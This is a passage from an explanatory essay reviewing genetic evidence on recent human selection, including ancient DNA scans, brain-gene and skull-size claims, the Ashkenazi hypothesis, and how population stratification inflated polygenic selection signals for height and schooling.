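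Field and colleagues (2016) studied roughly the last 100 generations in Britain, using the genomes of about 3,000 people. They counted singletons, variants that occur in only one person in the sample and are mostly recent mutations. If an allele has spread recently, its copies descend from a recent common ancestor and have had less time to collect new mutations nearby, so there are fewer singletons around them. *Where are the recent selective sweeps?*, a sceptical blog post on the subject, reports that only three places in the genome passed the threshold: the milk-digestion gene, a large cluster of immune genes and *WDFY4*, a gene involved in the response to viruses. (The study's claims about height used a different calculation, which later ran into trouble.)

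According to the post, the method can detect advantages above 0.5%. An advantage of 0.5% raises an allele's frequency from 50% to 62% over 100 generations. If the method could detect shifts that small, few alleles were under that much selection in Britain over the past 2,000 to 3,000 years. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of places in the genome where Akbari and colleagues reported selection, unless selection on most of them had weakened by then or the method missed more than its designers expected.

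### How 2% can mean thousands of places

Simon and Coop (2024), in *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift*, measured selection across the whole genome at once, without identifying particular alleles. An allele that becomes more common through drift in one period is equally likely to rise or fall in frequency in the next, while steady selection moves its frequency in the same direction in both. So if selection matters across the genome, changes in allele frequency in one period should tend to match those in another.

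Migration can also create such patterns. People with ancestry from the eastern steppe arrived in Britain in large numbers, and later arrivals brought back more early farmer ancestry. Many alleles therefore became more common and then less common, or the reverse. Simon and Coop estimated these effects from the ancestry of the skeletons and subtracted them.

They did this for England and Wales over about 5,500 years and for Bohemia, in today's Czech Republic, from about 5,600 to 3,000 years ago. Migration explained about 90% of the change in Bohemia and, at its peak, about 60% in Britain. After subtracting its effect, they found no sign of steady selection across the genome. This test could miss selection that changes direction quickly, but splitting the British periods in half did not change the result.

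They did find a weak trace of selection in Britain. Allele frequencies had varied 14.8% more than average in the fifth of the genome where selection should disturb neighbouring DNA most. Spread over the whole genome, that comes to about 3% of all change in allele frequencies. (*Where are the recent selective sweeps?* gives 3% as the contribution within those sensitive regions, which understates it.) The 3% also includes the removal of harmful mutations, so it isn't exactly comparable to the 2% that Akbari and colleagues attribute to directional selection, but both are tiny.

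Selection's small share of the total change doesn't imply the blog post's conclusion, which was that the dozen selected places a 2015 study found in 230 ancient genomes were probably outliers rather than the first of many. These percentages are shares of variance, the average of the squared changes. Suppose migration and drift typically moved an allele by 10 percentage points, up or down. The square of 10 is 100, and 2% of that is 2. Selection could have produced that 2 by moving every allele in the genome by 1.4 points, the square root of 2, or by moving only one allele in a hundred by 14 points.

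Akbari and colleagues' data suggest that selection acted at many places in the genome. The team projects at least 3,800 independent signals of directional selection, close enough to other variants to slightly affect the overwhelming majority of them. Researchers have also detected more of these places as they have studied more skeletons. The same team found 479 in nearly 16,000 genomes from western Eurasia and 40 in about 1,800 from eastern Eurasia.

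The share of total change is an even worse guide for mental traits. In the earlier example of a trait with 10,000 relevant places, a rise in allele frequency of half a percentage point at each one moved the average by one standard deviation. The square of a half is 0.25, so on the scale used here that shift would account for a quarter of one per cent of the change in allele frequencies. Simon and Coop say that their result does not contradict the evidence for selection on particular genes or on polygenic scores.

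It may also be wrong to treat migration and selection as competing explanations. Hawks argues that populations often grew and spread partly because they had useful alleles. If milk-drinking herders moved into a region and left more descendants there because they could digest milk, a method that first removes the effects of migration will also remove some of the effects of selection. No one knows how much this matters for the rest of the genome.

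### Was the 2007 paper right?

In April 2026, after Akbari and colleagues published their results in Nature, Hawks wrote that ancient DNA "confirms our model". He recalls that the 2007 team estimated that selection had affected about one gene in seven over 40,000 years. The 3,800 projected signals would correspond to about one protein-coding gene in six.

Hawks has a good case on the general point. The 2007 team said that selection had recently affected a large part of the genome when they could detect only a little of it, and ancient DNA supports this for West Eurasia. But the two numbers match so closely partly by luck. Hawks himself says that population history may have inflated the old estimate, while the inability to detect selection on standing variation lowered it.

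The two numbers also measure different things. The 2007 scan looked for new mutations, but only about a third of the places in the genome that Akbari and colleagues identified involve them. If the same proportion holds for all 3,800, about 1,300 involve new mutations. The 2007 team reported more than 2,800 in Europeans alone and thought that most were still undetected. The comparison is loose, because the 2007 scan reached further back in time and 3,800 is a minimum, but it suggests that many of the 2007 signals were either false positives or alleles that had stopped becoming more common.

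The explanation for the speed also needs revising. Population growth does little to explain the two-thirds of selected places in the genome where selection acted on standing variation, so the new environments must account for most of the change there. Humans after the Ice Age seem to have evolved more like the flies in the laboratory than the flies in the sprayed fields. Coop and colleagues had already proposed that humans adapt quickly through partial sweeps at many places at once, and Tennessen and Akey (2011), in *Parallel Adaptive Divergence among Geographically Diverse Human Populations*, had suggested moderate changes in existing variation.

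Whether evolution accelerated is a separate question, because answering it requires an earlier rate for comparison. The ancient genomes go back only 18,000 years, and the statistical model assumes that selection on each allele stayed constant over that period. Hawks's indirect argument still has some force. An allele with an advantage of 0.5% takes about 46,000 years to go from 1% to 99%. If thousands of alleles had been rising at that pace for several hundred thousand years, the genome would be full of completed sweeps, but it isn't. So either this much selection is recent, or it has been going on for a long time and keeps changing direction.

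Some acceleration is likely, given how much farming changed diets, diseases and settlements, but nobody has measured it, and the hundredfold figure is not a measurement. A direct test would need large numbers of genomes from well before farming. Africa, where the 2007 team saw the earliest rise in selection, would be the best place to test the role of population growth, but DNA survives poorly in warm ground.

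## What did brain genes, skulls and the Ashkenazi hypothesis show?

Genome scans could not show whether selection had changed how people think. Researchers looked for more direct evidence in genes that control brain growth, in inherited diseases and in old skulls.

### Two brain-growth genes

Primary microcephaly is a rare condition in which a child's brain grows to only a third or a quarter of the usual volume. It often results from two broken copies of a single gene. *Microcephalin* and *ASPM* are two of the genes that can cause it, and both seem to help neuron-producing cells divide, according to the review *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)*.

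In September 2005 the geneticist Bruce Lahn and his group at the University of Chicago published two papers in *Science* about variants of these genes that don't cause disease. Scientific American reported that they had analysed both genes in 90 people from around the world. For each gene, one variant was common even though it seemed to be very young, so they concluded that selection had favoured it. UChicago Medicine's *University of Chicago researchers find human brain still evolving* put the age of the *Microcephalin* variant at about 37,000 years and its frequency at about 70%. The *ASPM* variant seemed to be only 5,800 years old.

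HHMI, the medical institute that funded Lahn, linked these dates to the origins of culture, farming and writing, but the dates were far too imprecise to support this link. The 95% confidence interval for the *ASPM* variant ran from 14,000 years ago, during the Ice Age, to 500 years ago, after the invention of the printing press.

If the *ASPM* variant was 5,800 years old, selection on it must have been extremely strong. To go from one copy in a population of 10,000 to a frequency of 30% in 232 generations, it would have needed an advantage of about 4% per generation. If that advantage came entirely from intelligence, each copy would have had to add more than 2 IQ points, even if the cleverer half of the population left twice as many surviving children as the other half. With weaker selection on intelligence, each copy would have had to add even more.

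Several teams looked for such an effect. Rushton, Vernon and Bons (2007), in *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes Microcephalin and ASPM are associated...*, gave 644 Canadian adults two tests of mental ability and a questionnaire about helping others. They also measured the head size of 239 of the participants and gave them a second questionnaire, on social attitudes. Neither variant was related to any of these measures. Rushton was best known for arguing that races differ genetically in intelligence, so a wish for a null result is unlikely to explain this one.

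Rushton and colleagues also cite Woods and colleagues (2006), who had found no link between the variants and brain volume in 120 people. Both samples were small. The Canadian one could reliably rule out only an effect that explained 2% or more of the differences between people, and an *ASPM* variant worth 2 IQ points per copy would explain about 1%. But Lahn's own group then tested 2,393 people in five samples, which should have been enough to detect such an effect. Mekel-Bobrov and colleagues (2007) reported the result in a paper titled *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained by increased intelligence*.

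Other geneticists doubted that selection had favoured the variants at all. Currat and colleagues (2006) showed that a growing population spread over a large area could produce the same patterns without selection. When a few families settle new territory and have many descendants, their alleles become common there, whether useful or not. Lahn's group had compared *ASPM* with computer simulations. Yu and colleagues (2007) instead compared it with many other genes and found nothing unusual about it.

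Researchers also proposed that the variants affect how people hear or speak language. In 2007 two linguists noticed that populations in which the variants are common tend to speak languages that don't use pitch to distinguish words. *Tone and genes*, which repeated the analysis with more languages and better methods, found a weak relation for *ASPM* and none for *Microcephalin*. The *ASPM* relation is a correlation between populations, so it doesn't show that the variant changes how anyone hears or speaks.

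The original inference went wrong at an early step, because a broken gene can ruin brain growth even if its normal variants make no difference to brain size. Similarly, a car won't start without a battery, but a different brand of battery won't make it faster. *Genes, Cognition, and Communication*, a review of developmental disorders, presents the two genes as a warning against drawing conclusions about ordinary people from a disorder. The tests rule out a large effect on intelligence, but not a tiny one or selection for something unrelated to the brain.

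### The Ashkenazi hypothesis

Ashkenazi Jews descend from medieval communities in the Rhineland that later spread through central and eastern Europe. *Natural History of Ashkenazi Intelligence* (Cochran, Hardy and Harpending 2005) proposed that life in medieval Europe had selected them for verbal and mathematical ability. In the mechanism it proposed, as summarised in a critique by the anthropologist Brian Ferguson, *How Jews Became Smart* (2008), Christian societies confined Ashkenazi Jews for about 800 years to occupations that demanded cognitive skill, such as moneylending. Those who were good at this work grew richer and raised more surviving children. Because few outsiders married in, the favoured alleles stayed in the group.

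The hypothesis requires a plausible rate of selection. Cochran and colleagues put the average Ashkenazi IQ at 112 to 115, an estimate that other researchers dispute. If selection raised the average by 12 points in 800 years, or 32 generations, and heritability was 0.5, parents would have needed to average 0.75 IQ points above their generation. The cleverer half would have had to leave about 113 surviving children for every 100 left by the other half. That is ten times the selection pressure in the earlier example of a slow rise over ten thousand years.

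The novel part of the hypothesis concerns several severe inherited diseases that are unusually common among Ashkenazi Jews. Some of these diseases affect related chemical processes. One cluster, which includes Tay-Sachs disease and Gaucher disease, involves the breakdown of sphingolipids, fatty molecules found in nerve cells. Another involves DNA repair. Cochran and colleagues proposed that the alleles behind these clusters raise intelligence in people who carry one copy, and that selection therefore spread them despite the harm they do to children who inherit two.

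Selection can work this way. The sickle-cell allele became common in parts of Africa because a single copy protects against malaria. About one Ashkenazi Jew in 30 carries an allele for Tay-Sachs, which kills children who inherit two copies. If carriers had 1.7% more surviving children than non-carriers, this advantage would offset the deaths and keep the allele at its present frequency.

But these alleles could not have produced most of the supposed gain. Even if 15% of Ashkenazi Jews carried one of them and each carrier gained 5 IQ points, the average would rise by only 0.75 points. The rest would have to come from the many common alleles of small effect that influence intelligence in every population. So the hypothesis could be wrong about the disease alleles and still be right that selection favored higher intelligence.

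The usual explanation for the diseases is a founder effect. When a population descends from very few people, rare harmful alleles can become common by chance. Carmi and colleagues (2014) estimated from modern genomes that the ancestors of today's Ashkenazi Jews had passed through a bottleneck of about 350 people. If one of them carried a single copy of a disease allele, its frequency was already 1 in 700, far higher than that of most disease alleles. Many such alleles then disappeared by chance, while a few became much more common.

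Cochran and colleagues replied that a cluster of related diseases is too unlikely to be due to chance. Risch and colleagues (2003) had already tested a version of this argument. If selection had favoured the sphingolipid alleles in particular, their ages, frequencies or geographic distribution should differ from those of the other Ashkenazi disease alleles. They found no such difference, which suggests that the same process made both kinds common. Clusters are also easy to find after the fact, because a long list of inherited diseases will include some that share a chemical pathway.

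David Reich made this objection in his book *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018). He wrote that the diseases almost certainly became common through bad luck, because the few medieval people who had many descendants happened to carry the mutations.

Ancient DNA has since confirmed that the bottleneck happened early. Waldman and colleagues (2022) analysed the genomes of 33 fourteenth-century people from the Jewish cemetery in Erfurt, Germany. Many had long stretches of identical DNA on both copies of a chromosome, which happens when parents share recent ancestors. A third had the same maternal lineage, which is common in Ashkenazi Jews today, and eight carried disease alleles that still affect Ashkenazi Jews. So the population had already shrunk, and some of the alleles were already present, before much of the period in which selection was supposed to have acted. Selection is therefore not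 needed to explain the disease alleles, although carriers could still have had a small advantage.

The best test of the disease claim would compare the intelligence of carriers with that of their non-carrier siblings, who share their family background. Cochran and colleagues suggested this comparison, but no large study of this kind has settled the matter. The closest they came to direct evidence was a list of the jobs of Gaucher patients at a clinic in Jerusalem, which included many engineers and scientists. However, patients at one clinic are not a random sample, and people with the disease have two copies of the allele, while the hypothesis is about people with one.

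There is also little evidence on whether the most successful medieval Jews had more surviving children than their neighbours. The psychologist Steven Pinker recounts an older version of the idea, in which a gifted scholar married the daughter of the richest man. A custom that involved only a few scholars would have had little effect on a whole population. Testing the general claim about selection would require many more medieval genomes, from several towns and centuries. High test scores today do not settle the question, because a tradition of literacy and urban professions can raise scores without genetic change.

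### Smaller skulls since the Ice Age

While those hypotheses assume that people became cleverer, many skull measurements suggest that brains have become smaller since the Ice Age. The most detailed series comes from the anthropologist Maciej Henneberg, who compiled measurements of thousands of European skulls. Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, gives the estimated averages for men:

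| Period in Europe | Average volume inside the skull (ml) |
|---|---|
| Mesolithic (the last hunter-gatherers) | 1,567 |
| Neolithic and Copper Age | 1,496 |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 |
| Roman period | 1,452 |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 |
| Modern times | 1,391 |

The Mesolithic average is based on only 35 skulls, compared with more than 1,000 for the Neolithic. Hawks also found falls of 100 to 150 ml in China, Australia and southern Africa, though from much smaller samples. A large series of Nubian skulls from the past 3,400 years showed no clear trend.

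Most of the volumes in the table are estimates from the skull's outer dimensions, so they depend on how thick the bone is. If a typical skull kept the same outer dimensions but its bone were 5 mm thinner, the space inside would be about 180 ml larger, more than the whole reported fall. Henneberg corrected for average thickness, which leaves some uncertainty, but the falls also appear in direct measurements of volume.

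### When did the shrinking happen?

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) tried to date the decrease. They used 985 skulls of humans and their relatives from the past ten million years to estimate when the trend in brain size changed. The last change came about 3,000 years ago, after which brains shrank about 50 times as fast as they had grown earlier in human evolution. The team suggested that people in complex societies could rely on what others knew, and later on writing, so they no longer needed such large brains, which use a lot of energy. They compared these societies to ant colonies, which also divide labour and make decisions collectively.

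Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected that the dataset was too uneven to support such a precise date. Only 23 skulls dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. More than half of the skulls, 578, were from the last hundred years. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls by century and repeated the analysis, they found no change in the trend near 3,000 years ago and concluded that human brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

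DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk*. They conceded that the data were skewed towards recent people, replaced a questionable collection of modern skulls and added some from the critical period. They also pointed out that averaging by century gives a single old skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones. In the revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls more than 11,700 years old averaged 1,458 ml, compared with 1,304 ml for modern people.

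A few dozen scattered skulls can't date a worldwide change, but for the same reason, failing to find a change in the trend is weak evidence that nothing changed. Part of the difference in the reply's simple comparison may be geographical, because according to Hawks, the surviving Ice Age skulls come disproportionately from Europe, where people today have larger skulls than the world average. A series from one region, such as Henneberg's, avoids this problem and still shows a fall.

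The fall is better supported than the proposed explanation for it. Aboriginal Australians remained hunter-gatherers, without cities or writing, but the Australian skulls still shrank by about 130 ml. The kind of complex society that the comparison with ants requires therefore cannot have caused that change.

Researchers still disagree about whether human brains have shrunk. In Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*, Henneberg estimates that they shrank by about 10%, Villmoare sees no meaningful change, and Hawks says that brains shrank in "some human populations".

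### Did selection shrink them?

Smaller bodies explain only part of the fall in brain size. Hawks estimated that each kilogram of lost body weight should reduce brain volume by 4.3 ml. People have lost less than 5 kg on average since the Ice Age, which accounts for only about 22 ml. Height matters more, at about 9.5 ml per centimetre. Henneberg told Live Science that men became about 10 cm shorter between the end of the Ice Age and the farming villages of the middle Holocene, which would account for 95 ml. But in Europe most of the loss of height came before farming, when brains were not shrinking. Heights then stayed about the same for 4,000 to 6,000 years while brain volume fell by about 100 ml.

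Hawks concluded that selection had favoured smaller brains, perhaps because they need less food. He doubted that childhood conditions could explain the decrease, because brain size is highly heritable and children's brains reach 90% of their adult size early. But height is also highly heritable and still changes with living conditions, and brain scans now show a large change of the same kind in brain size.

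*Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants Born 1930 to 1970* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) reports brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Massachusetts. After adjustment for age and sex, the average volume inside the skull was 1,234 ml in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 ml in those born in the 1970s. Adjusting for height left most of the 87 ml difference. DeCarli and colleagues attribute it to better conditions in early life. Forty years is far too short for selection to have had such an effect, so if they are right, changes in childhood health or diet could also account for much of the fall in skull volume since the Ice Age.

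In Europe, some of the decline may also reflect differences that already existed between populations before they migrated. Farmers from Anatolia largely replaced the Mesolithic hunters, and herders from the steppe arrived later. Researchers who studied skulls alone could not separate the effect of these migrations from selection within a population. The 2026 ancient-DNA study found no selection on alleles that predict brain volume.

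### Smaller brains and ability

Even if selection shrank human brains, it did not necessarily make people less intelligent. The first study to compare brain size, measured from scans, with intelligence reported a correlation of 0.51 in 40 students, but the estimates fell as samples grew. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) reported a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 British adults who took a two-minute reasoning test. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, gives 0.276 for a larger British sample.

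Brain volume has fallen by about one standard deviation since the Ice Age. If these correlations were causal and held across thousands of years, the fall would have lowered intelligence by about 3 to 4 IQ points. There is good reason to doubt that they held for that long. In the Massachusetts study, women had 155 ml less volume inside the skull than men, about as much as the largest estimates of the fall since the Ice Age. But the review reports that the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate for its size. Such features could also have compensated for the smaller brains of people after farming began.

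### Crabtree's decline

Gerald Crabtree, a developmental biologist at Stanford, argued that human intelligence has declined, basing his case on mutations rather than skulls. In *Our Fragile Intellect* (2013), he offered to bet that an average citizen of Athens in 1000 BC would be among the brightest of our colleagues. He made the same bet for ancient people in Africa and Asia. According to the blog post *Press and Pop Culture* (2012), he thought our species had "perhaps reached a peak 2000–6000 years ago".

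Crabtree estimated that thinking requires 2,000 to 5,000 genes, and that a mutation in any of them may do harm. He argued that selection removed such mutations among hunter-gatherers, because those who made bad decisions died along with their children, but that bad decisions became less deadly in settled societies. He estimated that everyone had acquired two or more harmful mutations in these genes in the past 3,000 years, or about 120 generations.

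Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus (2013), in *Our robust intellect*, disputed the decline in the same journal, as did the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell in another reply. A central weakness of Crabtree's argument is that an estimate of how fast mutations arise doesn't give the rate of decline, because selection also removes them. At Crabtree's rate, one child in 60 would be born with a new harmful mutation. If each such mutation reduces its carrier's number of surviving children by 1%, the population settles at an average of 1.7 mutations per person, with as many disappearing as arising.

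If life became easier and this reproductive disadvantage halved, the average number of mutations would rise from 1.7 to about 2.4 over 120 generations. It would rise by the two that Crabtree proposed only if selection stopped completely. Selection did not stop 3,000 years ago, since nearly half of all children in many societies still died before adulthood until the nineteenth century. Selection also removes mutations fastest when they do the most damage to the brain, because people with severe intellectual disabilities rarely have children.

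Kalinka and colleagues note that Crabtree also counted somatic mutations, which arise in the body's cells during life. These can't build up over generations because children don't inherit them. The fall in schooling scores measured in Iceland doesn't support Crabtree either, because it happened when people with different common alleles had families of different sizes, rather than through new mutations.

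A slight increase in harmful mutations is still possible, particularly since child mortality fell. But Crabtree never measured a decline in ability. Like Lahn's group and the Utah researchers, he combined a fact about genes with a plausible account of what people once needed to be good at, without showing that the genetic change had affected anyone's thinking. Such accounts are easy to produce, because for almost any period of history one can find some reason why intelligence would have mattered more, or less, than before. To test them, researchers first needed alleles with measured links to cognition, which genome-wide association studies began to find in the 2010s.

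## Why did the first genetic scores mislead?

Genome-wide association studies gave researchers long lists of alleles with small measured effects, which let them look for selection too weak to notice at any single place in the genome. They started with height because it is easy to measure and they knew the most alleles for it. An error produced most of the evidence that, for several years, seemed to show that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. The same error affects scores for schooling and intelligence.

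### Adding up small shifts

If only drift has acted on two populations, about half of the alleles that make people taller should be more common in the first population and about half in the second. If nearly all of them are more common in the first, selection is a likely cause, even if no single allele's frequency differs much between the two.

Berg and Coop (2014), in *A Population Genetic Signal of Polygenic Adaptation*, turned this idea into a formal test. For each population they calculated the average polygenic score from the allele frequencies and the GWAS weights. They then worked out how much these averages should vary if only drift had acted:

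variance of the population averages = 2*FV*

*V* is the variance of the score among individuals in the ancestral population. *F* measures how far drift has moved the populations from their common ancestor, and researchers estimate it from many other alleles. If *F* is 0.005, the variance of the populations' average scores is 0.01*V*, so a population's average should typically differ from the ancestral average by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

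The full test also accounts for some populations being more closely related than others. It produces a single number, *Q*, which should be about one less than the number of populations if drift alone has acted. A much larger *Q* means the averages differ more than drift predicts.

Random errors in the weights, or the absence of most of the relevant alleles, make real selection harder for this test to detect but do not create false signals. Berg and Coop warned of an exception when the GWAS is confounded by ancestry. The errors in its weights will then match the differences in allele frequency between populations, and the test will detect selection that never happened.

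### The tall north

Turchin and colleagues (2012), whose finding Berg and Coop set out to replicate, had compared the frequencies of 139 alleles known to increase height in Americans of northern European descent and in Spaniards. 85 of the alleles were more common in the northerners, compared with about 70 expected by chance. The average difference in frequency was only 1.2 percentage points. When the comparison was extended to about 1,400 alleles, many of them less firmly linked to height, the statistical evidence against drift became overwhelming.

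Berg and Coop's test gave the same result for 161 height alleles in 52 populations from around the world. Most of the signal came from the French, whose score was higher than expected, and the Sardinians, whose score was lower. The worldwide result was no longer significant when either population was left out.

Other teams reported that ancient herders from the steppe had higher genetic scores for height than early European farmers. In *Detection of human adaptation during the past 2000 years*, Field and colleagues (2016) also applied their singleton method to height in Britain and reported that selection had shifted allele frequencies "across most of the genome".

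Most of these studies took their weights from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 GWASs with a total of 253,288 participants. Geneticists knew they could confuse ancestry with environment in such a mixture, so they checked the results in families. Turchin's team used 4,819 people from the Framingham study. Another team used about 17,500 pairs of siblings from several European countries and found the north-south pattern again. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) lists nine earlier studies, all with strong signals of selection on height.

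### The signal collapses

The UK Biobank made a better test possible because it had measured hundreds of thousands of people in one country. Two teams recalculated the height scores with weights from its roughly 337,000 participants with British ancestry. Both teams included scientists who had reported the original signal, with Berg, Coop and Field on one and Turchin and Reich on the other. The second team published its results in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019).

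Sohail and colleagues compared 19 European populations, so drift alone should give a *Q* of about 18. They calculated *Q* once with a large set of alleles, including many only weakly associated with height, and once with only the most firmly established ones.

| Source of weights | *Q*, large set of alleles | *Q*, firmly established alleles |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 1,100 | 48 |
| UK Biobank | 64 | 33 |
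| Expected from drift alone | 18 | 18 |

For the large set, the excess over drift fell 96%, from 1,082 to 46. When the team used weights from siblings in the UK Biobank, the excess disappeared. The gaps between ancient hunter-gatherers, farmers and herders also shrank greatly.

The British result also weakened when the weights changed. With GIANT weights, the correlation between the strength of an allele's association with height and the sign of its recent spread was 0.078, which is small but, across millions of places in the genome, too large to be explained by chance. With UK Biobank weights, Berg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.009.

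This left the 17,500 sibling pairs, which should have been immune to the problem. Berg and colleagues noticed that the sibling weights still followed the north-south gradient. They also found that the evolutionarily older allele seemed to increase height in 1,201 of the 1,642 places they examined, when they had no reason to expect much more than half. In November 2018, while Berg and colleagues were revising their paper, the team that had produced the weights confirmed that a software bug had left the effects of population structure in them. The corrected weights gave no consistent sign of selection. Berg and colleagues concluded that "what once appeared an ironclad example" of selection on many alleles at once "now lacks any strong support".

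Sohail and colleagues found that the alleles most firmly linked to height had become slightly more common in Britain, even when they estimated the effects from siblings. Later, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* reported a correlation of 0.012 with sibling-based effects, about a sixth of the original 0.078. Some selection for height may have occurred in Britain, but far less than the first studies implied.

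### How a harmless allele comes to raise height

The error was population stratification, a false association that appears when ancestry and environment vary together. Suppose that northerners and southerners have the same genetic potential for height, but northerners eat better as children and grow to 172 cm on average, compared with 170 cm in the south. Suppose also that drift has brought an allele with no effect on height to a frequency of 55% in the north and 45% in the south. A GWAS that includes 10,000 people from each region would find this:

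| Copies of the allele | Northerners | Southerners | Average height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,025 | 3,025 | 170.8 |
| 1 | 4,950 | 4,950 | 171.0 |
| 2 | 3,025 | 2,025 | 171.2 |

Each copy seems to add 0.2 cm. In fact, people with more copies are taller only because more of them are northerners.

Researchers adjust for this problem by summarising each participant's ancestry as a position on a few main gradients (principal components) and in effect comparing people with similar positions. Suppose the adjustment removes 95% of the error, so that each copy seems to add only 0.01 cm, an error too small to notice in a single allele. The average northerner has 1.1 copies and the average southerner 0.9, so this allele adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 cm to the difference between their scores.

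A thousand alleles like this would add 2 cm to the difference in scores. The scores would then match the real difference in height exactly, even though genes had contributed nothing to it. Five thousand would add 10 cm. A thousand random errors would mostly cancel out and typically leave a difference of only 0.06 cm. Stratification errors don't cancel, because the allele that is more common in the north always seems to increase height.

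This also explains why the false result was so believable. As the geneticist Sasha Gusev points out in *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, the scores always match the differences people can already see.

The height data fit this account. The GIANT and UK Biobank weights agreed closely overall, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. Where they differed, GIANT's weights tended to show the larger height-increasing effect for alleles more common in Britain than in Tuscany. This tendency accounted for only 6% of the variation in the differences. But weakly associated alleles have tiny real effects, so the error makes up a larger share of their weights. Including more of them inflated *Q* from 48 to 1,100.

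Field's team had studied only Britain, but their method was open to the same error because two biases happened to affect the same alleles. Northern Europeans are genetically less diverse than southern Europeans and have fewer singletons, so alleles typical of the north looked recently favoured. GIANT's weights made those alleles also appear to increase height.

In *Why structure matters*, a commentary on the two papers, Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019) urged great care with claims about human differences that depend on GWAS data. Their advice matters even more for mental traits. Gusev describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who compared standard GWAS effects with effects estimated within families. About 10% of the standard effect was unrelated to the family-based effect for height, compared with about 60% for cognitive performance.

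### Scores for schooling and intelligence

Before the height signal collapsed, Davide Piffer had begun to compare living populations in a similar way. In *Evidence for Recent Polygenic Selection on Educational Attainment and Intelligence* (2019), he calculated average genetic scores for 26 populations from 2,411 alleles associated with schooling, mostly in people of European descent. Across the 23 populations for which he had estimates of average IQ, the scores and the estimates had a correlation of about 0.9, which he attributed to selection.

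The IQ estimates are weak evidence. Piffer's figure for Gambians is 62, which would put most of the country in the range that psychologists associate with intellectual disability. The 23 populations also fall into a few continental groups whose members share much of their ancestry and often similar living conditions, so they are not independent cases.

Piffer tried to rule out chance by drawing 943 sets of random alleles. Their scores correlated with IQ at 0.33 on average, and none correlated as strongly as the score from the schooling alleles. But this check can't detect stratification. A GWAS had chosen the schooling alleles and which version of each counted as favourable, so any bias in the GWAS was built into their score but not into the random scores. Piffer also adjusted for the genetic distance between populations, which reduces the problem of shared ancestry but doesn't correct any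 bias in the weights.

A small bias would be enough to produce such a pattern. In a subset of about 1,270 alleles, the favourable version had an average frequency of 47.6% in the Yoruba of Nigeria and 50.7% in Finns, a difference of only three percentage points.

Scores are also harder to compare between continents. Most alleles in a GWAS are markers that people tend to inherit along with a nearby allele that affects the trait. In a distant population, the two may occur together less often, which makes the score less accurate. Rosenberg, Edge and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences*, add that populations can differ in a trait because their environments differ, without a corresponding difference in genetic propensity.

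To check Piffer's conclusion, the biologist Kevin Bird applied Berg and Coop's test to schooling scores in African and European samples in *No support for the hereditarian hypothesis of the Black–White achievement gap* (2021). As with height, standard weights gave a signal of selection, but weights from siblings did not. Bird also tested whether the individual schooling alleles differed more between the two groups than comparable alleles did, and again found no sign of selection.

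In July 2025, Piffer argued in a post that the second test misses selection on traits with many alleles because it looks at alleles one at a time. Bird (2025), in *Not so Fst*, replied that Piffer had overlooked the first test, which adds up small shifts. According to Bird, Piffer himself also reported in the post that he found no signal when he used sibling weights.

Piffer is right that the second test is weak, because selection can shift a trait considerably while barely changing the frequency of any single allele. He had called the results of such tests inconclusive in *Signals of Human Polygenic Adaptation* (2023). But the positive claim still lacks good support, because the signal in the stronger test depends on weights known to be biased.

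Bird also tried to calculate how much of the IQ gap could be genetic. He estimated that if the whole gap were genetic, a standard measure of genetic divergence between the two groups would be about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the schooling alleles it was only 0.11, so he concluded that genes could explain at most about a tenth of the variation between the groups. The calculation assumes that selection has not pushed the groups apart, which is the point in dispute. Bird supports that assumption with the sibling test, but sibling weights are too noisy to rule out a modest amount of selection. His work therefore shows that Piffer's evidence for selection fails, but it is weaker evidence that no selection occurred.

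Gusev shows how unstable these comparisons are. He calculated cognitive scores for the same set of people from around the world, first with standard weights and then with family-based ones. The European group scored highest with the standard weights, but with the family-based weights the African group did, at nearly a standard deviation above the world average. Changing one technical setting altered the ranking again. None of these rankings is credible, and Gusev doesn't believe them either.

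### The first ancient time series

Comparing ancient and modern people from one region avoids some of the problems of a worldwide comparison, but the first attempts had other serious weaknesses.

Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2017), a team that included Piffer, compared 99 ancient Eurasian genomes, from about 4,600 to 1,200 years ago, with those of 503 modern Europeans. They used three scores linked to cognition, one based on only nine alleles, and all three were higher in the modern group. But between 15% and 24% of scores built from random alleles showed at least as large a difference, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The ancient people also came from across Eurasia, so they were not simply the ancestors of the modern Europeans.

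Kuijpers and colleagues (2022) calculated scores for many traits from several hundred ancient European genomes. They reported that scores for height and intelligence rose after the Neolithic, the period when farming spread across Europe. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove the effects of migration or biased weights. Both teams took their weights from standard GWASs of Europeans. Neither used people's ancestry to predict how common each allele should have been at a given date.

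Migration alone can raise a population's average genetic score. Suppose hunter-gatherers in Europe and farmers in Anatolia had lived apart long enough for drift to leave the farmers' average 0.3 standard deviations higher. If the farmers then moved to Europe and contributed 80% of the later population's ancestry, the average there would rise by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 standard deviations. The change in allele frequencies would be real, but selection would not have caused it.

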